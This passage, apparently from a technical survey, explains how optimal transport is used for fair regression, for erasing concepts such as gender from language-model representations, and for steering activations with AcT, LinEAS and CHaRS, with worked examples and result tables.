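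$$g(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f(x,s))\big).$$

The formula finds the person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and takes the weighted average. For example, suppose three quarters of job applicants belong to group A, and a model predicts their salaries in thousands of dollars:

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | Fair prediction |
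|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Second | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Third | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| Highest | 90 | 50 | 80 |

Parity raises the mean squared error by the average squared change in the predictions, which for two groups is $p_A p_B W_2^2$. The squared gaps between the groups average 700, so the increase is $0.75 \times 0.25 \times 700 = 131.25$, equivalent to a typical change of about \$11,500. Equalizing only the means would raise the error by 117, but a quarter of group A would then have predictions above \$70,000, compared with nobody in group B.

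Chzhen and colleagues estimate the ranks and quantiles from unlabeled examples, adding a little noise to break ties. The parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of predictions at or below any threshold. With 10,000 unlabeled examples per group, the expected gap is at most 0.06, no matter how good the original model is. The table shows their results with random forests on five datasets.

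| Prediction | Groups | Squared error: before, after | Parity gap: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in communities | Share of black residents | 0.020, 0.033 | 0.45, 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | Race | 0.046, 0.064 | 0.11, 0.02 |
| Young people's grades | Race | 0.055, 0.070 | 0.55, 0.03 |
| Secondary school grades | Gender | 3.59, 4.18 | 0.45, 0.02 |
| University grades | Gender | 1.31, 1.49 | 0.10, 0.01 |

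The formula explains the large relative increase in the first row. The two groups of communities are about equally large, with average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in means alone should therefore add $0.25 \times 0.22^2 \approx 0.012$ to the error, nearly all of the observed 0.013 increase.

Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently proved a similar result for predictions with several coordinates, as Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge. A later variant, *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026), requires parity only in a tail of the predictions, such as the highest predicted salaries.

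Xian and colleagues (2023) derived a similar correction for classifiers, which was the post-processing baseline in the biography experiment. It treats each person's class probabilities as a point and each class as a corner of the space of probability vectors. If the model gives class $k$ probability $q_k$, assigning the person to that class has an expected error of $1-q_k$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of the point and the corner. The lowest error under parity is therefore the cost of transporting every group to the same distribution over corners, with that distribution chosen to minimize the total cost.

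Suppose four loan applicants in group A have repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in group B have 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Approving everyone above 0.5 gives an expected error rate of 25%, but approves three people from A and one from B. Under parity, which requires equal approval rates, the best choice is to approve the top two in each group, which raises the error rate to 30%. Parity does not equalize true positive rates, which may be why this method barely narrowed the gap in those rates for BERT.

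All these corrections need the group label when the model makes a prediction. They also leave the model's internal representations unchanged, so another predictor could still recover the group from them.

### How much information perfect erasure removes

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much an edited representation $Z$ can reveal about the original $X$ if it reveals nothing about a concept $A$. It measures this by the mutual information $I(Z;X)$, the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. Since the edit has access only to $X$, independence from $A$ gives

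$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A),$$

where $H(X \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the original once the concept is known. The paper assumes finitely many representations, none of which occurs in more than one group. The ceiling then equals $H(X) - H(A)$, so removing a balanced yes-or-no concept need cost only one bit.

If each group has, say, 1,000 equally likely states, one can easily reach the ceiling by pairing the states of the two groups and giving both members of a pair the same code. When the groups' probabilities do not match up, random assignments can still always reach the ceiling if there are enough codes. The paper says it is out of reach in this case and uses random assignments that lose some information. Suppose group A's two states have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and group B's both have 0.5. Three codes with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 are enough. A's first state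 uses the first two codes and its second state uses the third, while B's first state uses the first code and its second state uses the other two. Each code then has the same probability in both groups, and the code and group together identify the state. del Barrio and colleagues' weighted copies work the same way.

Mutual information does not depend on which states share a code. A code that means "nurse" for women and "engineer" for men contributes as much mutual information as one that means "nurse" for both, but a profession classifier without access to gender can use only the second. Optimal transport tends to pair similar states, which makes useful codes more likely.

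On real text embeddings, the paper's method has to estimate the groups' densities, in one case in 3,072 dimensions. The edited word vectors still leaked less information about gender, and the edited embeddings of online comments less about religion, than those from earlier methods. The edited vectors were about as informative as those from other nonlinear methods.

### Erasing concepts from hidden states

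Recent methods train an edit to make the groups' distributions alike, without computing a transport map. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger describe LEOPARD, which learns a single orthogonal projection for all texts. It minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected groups, a measure that compares the average similarity of points within groups to the average similarity between groups. With the Gaussian similarity function they use, this measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. Training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero, and a projection can remove a concept only by discarding whole dimensions. Applying LEACE before LEOPARD improved the results.

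*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) minimizes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the sum of squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the label. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and label are independent. Obliviator reduces HSIC gradually by training a series of small networks. Each network is also trained to preserve dependence on the original representation and on task labels, if available. A further step between networks makes the remaining information easier to use. Independence is guaranteed only when HSIC is exactly zero, so the guarantee does not extend to the trained networks.

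In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder. Its encoder turns the state $x$ into a code $z$, and its decoder reconstructs $x$ from $z$ and the concept label. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the code and the label. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code reaches the ceiling $H(X \mid A)$.

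The table shows how well nonlinear classifiers recovered gender and profession from BERT's vectors for biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a network to spread out the representations within each group. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
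| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
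| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The autoencoder preserves much more information about profession at a similar level of gender leakage, though the two sets of measurements are only roughly comparable. On Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was about 81% for predicting profession but still about 63% for predicting gender.

Near-chance results also depend on the probe, the classifier used to look for the concept. When one probe scores at chance, another might still find the concept, unless the distributions are identical. Akbari and colleagues tried several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy. On BERT vectors, they found gender accuracy at least 8 points above chance for every earlier method they compared, including FaRM and KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured only about 3 points for KRaM on the same kind of vectors. Differences in how the two teams ran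 the methods may also have contributed to this gap.

Erased representations may also be unusable inside the original model. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output can have fewer dimensions than its input, so the next layer may not accept it as input. The autoencoder avoids this because its decoder returns a state of the original size. The autoencoder can also be used for steering, by giving the decoder a different concept label.

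Simai and colleagues prove that this changes only the concept, but their proof assumes that no rearrangement of the remaining content leaves its distribution unchanged. That assumption can hold for a finite set of contents with distinct probabilities, but never for a continuous distribution. So in theory the decoder could pair a male nurse with a female engineer, although the smoothness of trained networks probably makes this less likely.

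They tested steering on Qwen2.5-7B, varying each method's strength and comparing settings at which the continuations stayed equally close to the prompt's topic. At moderate strength, the autoencoder lowered the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.037, with a perplexity of 4.77. The Gaussian map lowered it to 0.034 with a perplexity of 5.28, and activation addition lowered it to 0.047 with a perplexity of 4.98. At the highest strength, the autoencoder and the Gaussian map both reached 0.018, with perplexities of 6.86 and 7.66. The nonlinear autoencoder's advantage here is therefore mainly in fluency.

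### When the concept and the task are correlated

If a representation is independent of the group, so is every prediction made from it. If the two groups have different label distributions, some of those predictions must be wrong. For equally common groups, the error rate is at least half the total variation distance between their label distributions. In the dialect experiment, where 80% of African-American English tweets and 20% of Standard American English tweets were positive, this distance is 0.6, so no predictor can exceed 70% accuracy on such data after perfect erasure. With shares of 95% and 5%, the limit is 55%.

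Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more as they made the tweet dataset more skewed. They attribute this to poorer estimates of HSIC in skewed samples. But if the test data are equally skewed, part of the loss is unavoidable even with perfect estimates.

For the biographies, the correlation between gender and profession explains less of the lost accuracy. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments, a classifier trained on unedited vectors predicted profession with 79.5% accuracy, and the total variation distance between its predictions for men and women was about 0.285. Changing the predictions for 28.5% of the less common gender, about 13% of all people, would make the two distributions equal. Even if every change caused an error, accuracy would still be about 66%. Most of the methods in the table are less accurate than this, so they discard more information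 about profession than parity requires. Akbari and colleagues' results with DeepSeek-LLM-7B also suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. When Obliviator was given profession labels, it reduced gender accuracy to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy.

A less demanding goal is to remove only the information about the concept that the task label does not reveal. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) measures this by training separate linear probes for the concept within each task class. A representation could pass this test and still reveal that a nurse is more likely to be a woman, because that can be inferred from the profession alone.

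## One map per coordinate: Activation Transport and LinEAS

Activation Transport (AcT), which Rodríguez and colleagues developed at Apple, gives each coordinate its own map and ignores how the coordinates vary together. It does so because matching the distribution of a single coordinate takes only sorting, while matching the joint distribution of thousands of coordinates takes a trained network or a density estimate. AcT's successor, LinEAS, also uses one map per coordinate but trains the maps of all layers jointly.

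### Fitting a line to sorted samples

For one coordinate, let $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(n)}$ be the sorted source values and $b_{(1)} \le \dots \le b_{(n)}$ the sorted target values. The exact quantile map sends each $a_{(i)}$ to $b_{(i)}$. Storing such a map for every coordinate of a large model would take too much memory, so AcT replaces it with the line $\omega a + \beta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(b_{(i)} - \omega a_{(i)} - \beta\big)^2 .$$

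Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\beta = m_b - \omega m_a$, so the line sends the source mean to the target mean. Write $\tilde a_{(i)}$ and $\tilde b_{(i)}$ for the deviations from the two means. The sum becomes $\sum_i (\tilde b_{(i)} - \omega \tilde a_{(i)})^2$, and its derivative with respect to $\omega$ vanishes when

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\, \tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}.$$

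The conference version of the paper has this formula, but the preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues mistakenly puts the target's sum of squares in the denominator. If the target values are twice the source values, the correct slope is 2, but the preprint's formula gives 1/2.

Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the two standard deviations and $r$ the correlation between the sorted samples. The numerator is then $n\,r\,s_a s_b$ and the denominator $n\,s_a^2$, so

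$$\omega = r\,\frac{s_b}{s_a}.$$

The Gaussian map in one dimension has slope $s_b/s_a$. AcT's slope is smaller by the factor $r$, which equals 1 only if the two samples have the same shape apart from a shift and a stretch. The source mapped by AcT therefore has standard deviation $r s_b$ and is slightly too narrow, but it is still closer to the target than the source mapped by the Gaussian map. An increasing map preserves the order of the points, so the sum that AcT minimizes, divided by $n$, is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the mapped source and the target. No other increasing affine map gives a smaller distance.

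The sorted source numbers 0, 1, 2 and 5 have a correlation of 0.89 with the sorted target numbers 4, 5, 9 and 10. The squared distance between the two samples is 26.5 before any edit.

| Map | Slope | Source numbers go to | Standard deviation (target: 2.55) | Squared distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 1 | 5, 6, 7, 10 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| AcT | 1.21 | 4.57, 5.79, 7, 10.64 | 2.27 | 1.34 |
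| Gaussian map | 1.36 | 4.27, 5.64, 7, 11.09 | 2.55 | 1.42 |

Rodríguez and colleagues call the fitted line Linear-AcT and the version with slope 1 Mean-AcT. They justify the straight line by observing that most coordinates in current models have a single peak. If a coordinate had several peaks, the exact map would be curved.

### Matching every coordinate but not the distribution

Suppose that in both classes two coordinates are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but their correlation is 0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target. Each coordinate already has the target's distribution, so Mean-AcT, Linear-AcT and even the exact quantile maps leave every state in place. Yet the classes remain easy to tell apart. Guessing "source" whenever the two coordinates have the same sign is right about 80% of the time. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the classes is 1.6. The Gaussian map removes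 it with the matrix

$$W = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which shrinks the cloud to a third of its width along one diagonal and triples its width along the other.

Increasing maps that act on one coordinate at a time cannot do this. Linear maps with positive slopes leave the correlation between two coordinates unchanged, and curved increasing maps preserve the ranks of the points in each coordinate. So exact quantile maps reach the target only if the coordinates depend on one another in the same way in both classes. In that case, the quantile maps together are also the optimal transport map, because they form the gradient of a sum of convex functions, one per coordinate.

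Correcting the widths can even increase the mismatch. Suppose the target coordinates have variance 4 instead of 1, still with a correlation of −0.8. The means agree, so Mean-AcT changes nothing and the squared distance stays at 5.2. Linear-AcT doubles both coordinates. Each coordinate then has exactly the same distribution as in the target, but the squared distance rises to 6.4 because doubling stretches the cloud most along the diagonal where the target is narrow.

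Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that treating coordinates as independent limits the method, and say they accepted this to save computation and memory. Both versions of AcT equalize the class means on the fitting sample, so affine predictors fail there, but a quadratic predictor can use the remaining differences in correlation.

### From single maps to a steered model

A map in one layer changes the input to every later layer, so maps that each correct the full difference may correct it several times over. AcT therefore fits the maps one layer at a time, running the examples through the model again with all earlier maps in place and fitting the next layer's maps to the new states.

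As the paper defines this procedure, however, the target examples also pass through the maps, which can defeat its purpose. Suppose two layers pass states on unchanged, and the means of two classes differ by 5. The first map adds 5 to the source states. If the target states stay where they were, the second map has nothing left to correct. But if the first map also moves the target states by 5, the means still differ by 5, and the second map adds another 5. This may be why fitting the layers in order made little difference in practice. On Gemma2-2B with Linear-AcT, Rodríguez and colleagues found that 0.56% of continuations were toxic when they fitted the layers in order and 0.65% when they fitted them all at once. For Mean-AcT, the figures were 0.54% and 0.62%. These differences are within the variation between runs.

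A few hundred sentences contain few extreme values, so the fitted line is least reliable at the ends of the source distribution. To remove a concept, AcT moves a value only if it lies between the smallest and largest source values in the fitting sample. In the numerical example, AcT moves 5 to 10.64 but leaves 5.1 unchanged. Rodríguez and colleagues compared several ranges on Gemma2-2B, and this one reduced toxicity the most among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by less than one point. To induce a concept, AcT moves all values.

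AcT fits its maps to averages over the tokens of a sentence but applies them to the states of single tokens during generation. Single tokens vary more than averages, so many values may fall outside the range, and the slopes reflect differences between sentences rather than between tokens. Averaging still gave the best compromise among four options. Fitting to the last token left fewer toxic continuations (0.47%, against 0.70% with averaging), but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 53.1% to 48.5%, while averaging lowered it to 51.9%.

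The steering strength $\lambda$ interpolates between the original value and its destination:

$$T_\lambda(a) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a).$$

For example, Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B towards football and had it continue "Once upon a time". At strength 0 the story is about an old man who gathers mushrooms, at 0.5 about a woman who plays soccer on Saturdays, and at 1 about watching football on television.

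They present this bounded strength as an advantage over earlier methods, which add $\lambda$ times a vector and have no natural maximum. But for a mean shift, interpolating is the same as adding $\lambda$ times a vector, since $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda(a+\beta) = a + \lambda\beta$. A strength of 1 has a clear meaning for Mean-AcT because $\beta$ is the full mean difference, not because of the interpolation.

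AcT stores two numbers per coordinate. For 52 normalization layers in Gemma2-2B, with 2,304 coordinates each, this takes 0.91 megabytes. The matrices of full Gaussian maps for the same layers would take about 1.1 gigabytes. At a fixed strength, one can fold AcT's map into the weights of a preceding linear layer, so steering adds no computation. This works only when the map applies to every value, because a map restricted to a range is no longer affine.

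### Earlier steering methods in the same form

Rodríguez and colleagues write eight earlier methods as a slope and a constant for each coordinate.

| Method | Slope | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 1 | Difference between the states of one pair of prompts |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 1 | Mean difference |
| Inference-time intervention, mean version | 1 | Mean difference, in selected attention heads |
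| Inference-time intervention, classifier version (ITI-C) | 1 | Vector perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary |
| Representation engineering | 1 | Difference between two prompts, computed anew for each input |
| Entropic activation steering | 1 | Approximately the target mean |
| AURA | Lower for coordinates that detect the concept better | 0 |
| Det-zero | 0 | Target mean |

"Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations" concludes that most earlier steering methods are equivalent to a mean shift. This is exactly true of CAA and the mean version of inference-time intervention. Activation addition gives only a rough estimate of the mean difference, and a classifier's direction may differ considerably from it. AURA scales a coordinate down and Det-zero replaces it with a fixed value, so neither is a shift.

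None of the eight methods fits its slope to the spread of both classes. Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT differ only in the slope, so comparing them shows what correcting the spread adds.

### What the slope adds

For toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and counted the continuations that a trained classifier flagged as toxic. For truthfulness, they used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and counted how often the model gave the correct answer the highest probability. The results are averages over five runs at strength 1, using the type of layer that worked best for each method.

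| Measure | Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| | Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Perplexity of continuations | Gemma2-2B | 6.68 | 7.59 | 7.99 |
| | Llama3-8B | 5.68 | 6.36 | 6.28 |
| MMLU when steered against toxicity | Gemma2-2B | 53.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| | Llama3-8B | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma2-2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
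| | Llama3-8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

The slope makes no measurable difference to toxicity, perhaps partly because so little toxicity remains. Both methods leave about five toxic continuations in 1,000 on Gemma2-2B, where a gap of 0.02 percentage points is a fifth of one continuation. But a language model used as a second judge flagged many more continuations and did not favor Linear-AcT either. It judged 4.10% toxic with Mean-AcT and 4.14% with Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, and 5.60% and 6.68%, respectively, on Llama3-8B.

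The near ties suggest that most of the benefit comes from moving the means, just as the mean shift removed 25 of the 26.5 units of squared distance in the numerical example. The shape of the distributions may still matter for toxicity, because Linear-AcT corrects only the widths of single coordinates, which can move the joint distribution closer to the target or further away. The slope did help preserve variety. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap among generated texts, was 0.130 without steering, 0.134 with Linear-AcT and 0.140 with Mean-AcT.

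Linear-AcT does only slightly better on TruthfulQA. Its lead is about eight of the benchmark's 817 questions on Gemma2-2B and three on Llama3-8B. The choice of layers mattered more. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT reached 26.0% when applied to all normalization layers, whereas neither map exceeded 22.5% on any other type of layer.

The two maps differed most when Rodríguez and colleagues induced concepts. For each of seven concepts, such as football, clouds and churches, they fitted maps from 700 sentences about other things to 700 sentences about the concept. They then generated 500 sentences at each of several strengths and used a language model to judge whether each one referred to the concept. The share of sentences that did peaked near strength 1 with Linear-AcT, at a median of 87%, and near 2.5 with Mean-AcT. ITI-C reached a share similar to Linear-AcT's at a strength of about 5.

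"Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations" attributes Mean-AcT's peak at a higher strength to its poorer approximation of the transport map. At strength 1, both maps give the fitting sentences the same mean, so the difference must come from the slopes. Sentences about one concept probably vary less than sentences about a mixture of topics, which would lower Linear-AcT's slopes, and the factor $r$ lowers them further. Linear-AcT may therefore pull states closer to the concept's mean. Mean-AcT can compensate with a strength above 1, so the position of the peak matters mainly to users who want a default strength that works without a search.

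Even this difference disappeared in image generators. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps between 2,048 image captions and the same captions with added style tags, such as "anime" or "watercolor". On Stable Diffusion XL, Linear-AcT raised the share of images that a classifier labeled as having the style from about 12% to about 95%, while keeping about 80% of the similarity to the original prompt. Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT both worked best at strength 1, while ITI-C needed strength 2 on this model.

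The maps were also used to stop image generators from drawing things that a prompt excludes. When asked for a plate of food from which "a pink elephant is missing", these models tend to draw the elephant. Applying a map from prompts that mention the elephant to prompts that omit it made the elephant fade as the strength increased. ITI-C needed stronger edits to do the same, and those edits destroyed the rest of the image.

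### Training all the maps together

AcT fits each map without accounting for its effect on later layers. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) keep one line per coordinate but learn the lines for all layers at once. They later published the work as *LinEAS*, short for linear end-to-end activation steering.

The source sentences pass through the model with all the maps in place, while the target sentences pass through the unchanged model. Let $\xi_{\ell j}$ be the resulting source values of coordinate $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $\eta_{\ell j}$ the corresponding target values. The training loss is

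$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} W_2\big(\xi_{\ell j},\, \eta_{\ell j}\big)^2 ,$$

where each term again requires only sorting. Gradient descent adjusts all slopes and constants together, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A map in an early layer thus also answers for the mismatches it causes further on.

The loss compares one coordinate at a time, but it can still depend on some differences in correlation. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the sum of the two coordinates has variance 3.6 in the source and 0.4 in the target. If a later layer computes this sum, the mismatch appears in a single coordinate of that layer. Lines with positive slopes cannot change the correlation, but they can reduce the mismatch in the sum by matching the original coordinates less closely, for instance by shrinking both.

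The loss also has no term for how far the states move, so optimal transport measures the remaining mismatch but no longer selects the map that moves the states least. Only an optional penalty favors maps close to the identity. It sums $|\omega - 1|$ and $|\beta|$ over all coordinates and adds the lengths of the vectors that these deviations form in each layer. After every gradient step, the algorithm moves each deviation a fixed amount towards zero, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that amount. Coordinates whose deviations are both zero stay unsteered. The length terms can switch off whole layers in the same way. On Qwen-7B, maps that changed only about 1% of the coordinates reduced toxicity as much as maps that changed all of them, and did less harm to perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

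In the main comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues used no penalty and only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Besides RealToxicityPrompts, they tested on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set of 2,546 prompts that elicit toxic text more often. They also fine-tuned each model by reinforcement learning, but the reward came from the same classifier that later scored the results, which gave the fine-tuned models an unfair advantage.

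| Model | Method | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic, TET | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.00% | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.0% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.76% | 14.78 | 52.4% |
| | LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.02% | 15.46 | 52.2% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.83% | 3.47% | 15.38 | 52.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | None | 3.00% | 23.09% | 13.67 | 61.0% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.50% | 13.88% | 13.88 | 60.1% |
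| | LinEAS | 1.07% | 12.70% | 14.10 | 60.0% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 1.07% | 7.94% | 13.70 | 60.8% |

LinEAS clearly beats Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, with slightly higher perplexity. Its lead is small on Qwen-1.5B, and the two methods tie on DeepSeek-7B. Training took 564 seconds for LinEAS, 16 for Linear-AcT and 5,940 for reinforcement learning.

LinEAS's advantage over Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B may be mostly that it needs fewer examples. In the original AcT experiments, which used more sentences, Linear-AcT left 0.56% of continuations toxic on the same model. The comparison with 32 sentences also applied each method to the type of layer where it worked best, the attention output for Linear-AcT and the normalization layers for LinEAS.

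In the same experiments, the mean difference performed much worse than in the AcT paper. CAA, which adds it to the residual stream between blocks, did not change Gemma2-2B's toxicity when applied only at the middle layer. When applied at every layer, it reduced MMLU accuracy to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Mean-AcT also adds a mean difference in many layers but does not cause such damage, so the harm probably comes from where and how often CAA adds the vector, not from using a shift.

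Joint training helped most when Rodríguez and colleagues combined two concepts. They fitted a separate map on Gemma2-2B for each of five concepts, including night, elephants and fishing, using 50 sentences per concept. With a single map, Linear-AcT induced the concept in 82% of generated sentences and LinEAS without a sparsity penalty in 73%. When they applied two maps in succession, both concepts appeared in only 1.3% of sentences with Linear-AcT. LinEAS reached 16% without the penalty and 19% with it, so the penalty contributed little to the improvement. Prompting the model for both concepts achieved 17%.

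LinEAS and Linear-AcT scored almost the same on automatic measures of image style, at 0.30 and 0.29. But when ten people compared images from LinEAS, Linear-AcT and ITI-C, they preferred the LinEAS image in 63% of 1,000 comparisons.

LinEAS applies its maps to every input, including harmless text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a logistic regression that sets the steering strength from the current hidden state, and trains it together with the maps. With the LinEAS loss alone, the learned strengths end up close to 1 for all inputs, because nothing in this loss favors leaving a state unchanged. The method therefore also penalizes changes to states that should stay unchanged. This penalty can compare each state directly with its original value, so it doesn't need a distance between distributions.

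### Giving some examples more weight

All these fits weight every example of a concept equally, although some sentences express it more clearly than others. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, October 2026) instead weights the examples by an influence function, which estimates how a model would change if its training had given one text slightly more weight.

They define the concept by sentence openings with two possible endings, for instance one about a giraffe and one about a cloud. Let $q$ be the average direction, in the space of the model's weights, that makes the first ending more likely relative to the second. The influence of an example $z$ is

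$$I(z) = -\,q^\top (G + \delta I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the model's loss on $z$, $G$ measures how strongly changes in the model's parameters alter its predictions on ordinary text, and $\delta$ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. An example scores highly if learning from it would promote the concept without changing much else. Dixon and colleagues split the score by layer and turn the scores in each layer into positive weights that add up to 1.

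With unequal weights, matching by rank has to split some of the mass. Suppose two source values have weight 0.5 each, while the lower target value has weight 0.7 and the higher has 0.3. The lower source value goes entirely to the lower target value, and the higher source value sends 0.2 to the lower target value and 0.3 to the higher. The slope is the covariance of source and target under this coupling divided by the variance of the source, which reduces to AcT's correct formula when all weights are equal. When suppressing toxicity, the weights apply to the toxic source examples instead of the targets.

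The table shows their results at strength 1. Concept presence is an average over the same seven concepts as in the AcT experiments, and the toxicity figures are for TET prompts.

| Model and method | Concept present | MMLU | Toxic | MMLU | TruthfulQA, 32 pairs | TruthfulQA, 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 1.8% | 54.9% | 13.3% | 55.0% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| AcT | 70.8% | 46.6% | 4.8% | 52.4% | 24.5% | 25.6% |
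| Weighted AcT | 72.1% | 26.7% | 1.8% | 43.8% | 27.8% | 25.5% |
| LinEAS | 54.4% | 49.9% | 3.6% | 52.0% | 21.2% | 21.4% |
| Weighted LinEAS | 58.4% | 48.9% | 3.3% | 52.0% | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered | 3.5% | 55.7% | 23.2% | 56.2% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| AcT | 25.1% | 43.1% | 16.6% | 51.7% | 27.4% | 28.4% |
| Weighted AcT | 2.9% | 28.9% | 15.9% | 27.6% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| LinEAS | 28.7% | 49.7% | 12.0% | 55.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
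| Weighted LinEAS | 42.0% | 41.0% | 11.2% | 55.4% | 25.7% | 25.3% |

Weighted AcT often damages the model. When inducing concepts, it brings MMLU accuracy close to chance on both models, and on Llama-3.2-3B the concept doesn't appear. A likely cause is that the weights leave too few effective examples. In a test with 1,000 toxicity examples, weighting in the middle layers was equivalent to using only 10 to 100 of them. Estimates of spread from so few examples are unreliable. The slopes are too small if the weighted target sample is too narrow, and too large if the weighted source sample is.

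Weighting works better with LinEAS, at least for toxicity, where MMLU accuracy stays the same. The gains on TET prompts are small. In another toxicity test, the share of outputs that a language model judged toxic fell from 9.5% to 1.8% on Gemma-2-2B and from 10.1% to 5.2% on Llama-3.2-3B.

The unweighted rows also provide a comparison of AcT and LinEAS from outside Apple. AcT did better on TruthfulQA with both models and induced concepts more often on Gemma-2-2B, though with a larger drop in MMLU accuracy. LinEAS reduced toxicity more on TET prompts, so joint training is not always an improvement. Dixon and colleagues compared all methods at the same strength and left a comparison at equal loss of model ability to future work.

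They argue that influence measures something that simpler scores don't, because its ranking of examples had a correlation of only 0.32 with a ranking by how far each example's hidden state lies along the concept direction. But the low correlation doesn't show that the influence ranking is better. They did not report steering with weights from the simpler score, so the gains might come from any reasonable way of giving weak examples less weight.

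## Mapping clusters to clusters: CHaRS and its independent test

Gaussian maps and coordinate-wise maps both treat the toxic texts as a single population. But toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenities and attacks on groups of people, and the hidden states of each kind may lie in a different region. Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering (CHaRS), which Abdullaev and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, divides each class into clusters, matches source clusters to target clusters by optimal transport, and moves each state by a mixture of the resulting shifts. Makarov's *One Vector or Many?* (October 2026) examined how much CHaRS differs from adding the mean difference.

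### Transport between two mixtures

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so it can have several peaks. Let the source mixture have component weights $p_i$, means $a_i$ and covariances $S_i$, and let the target mixture have component weights $q_j$, means $b_j$ and covariances $S'_j$. The Wasserstein-2 distance between them has no closed form in general.

Delon and Desolneux (2020) made the problem tractable by allowing only couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. The best coupling of this kind has two levels. Within each matched pair of Gaussians, it follows the Gaussian map. Between the Gaussians, it follows a small table $P$ that minimizes

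$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, W_2\big(\mathcal N(a_i,S_i),\, \mathcal N(b_j,S'_j)\big)^2 ,$$

where row $i$ adds up to $p_i$ and column $j$ to $q_j$. With four Gaussians on each side, the table has 16 entries, however many coordinates the hidden states have. The cost is never below the true squared Wasserstein-2 distance, because the restriction only removes couplings.

This coupling is not yet a map. One source Gaussian may send mass to several target Gaussians, and a state where two source Gaussians overlap could belong to either. Barycentric projection resolves both ambiguities by sending each state to the average of its possible destinations, as del Barrio and colleagues did with census records. If $\rho_i(h)$ is the probability that state $h$ came from source Gaussian $i$, and $T_{ij}$ is the Gaussian map from $i$ to $j$, then

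$$T(h) = \sum_{i}\rho_i(h) \sum_j \frac{P_{ij}}{p_i}\, T_{ij}(h).$$

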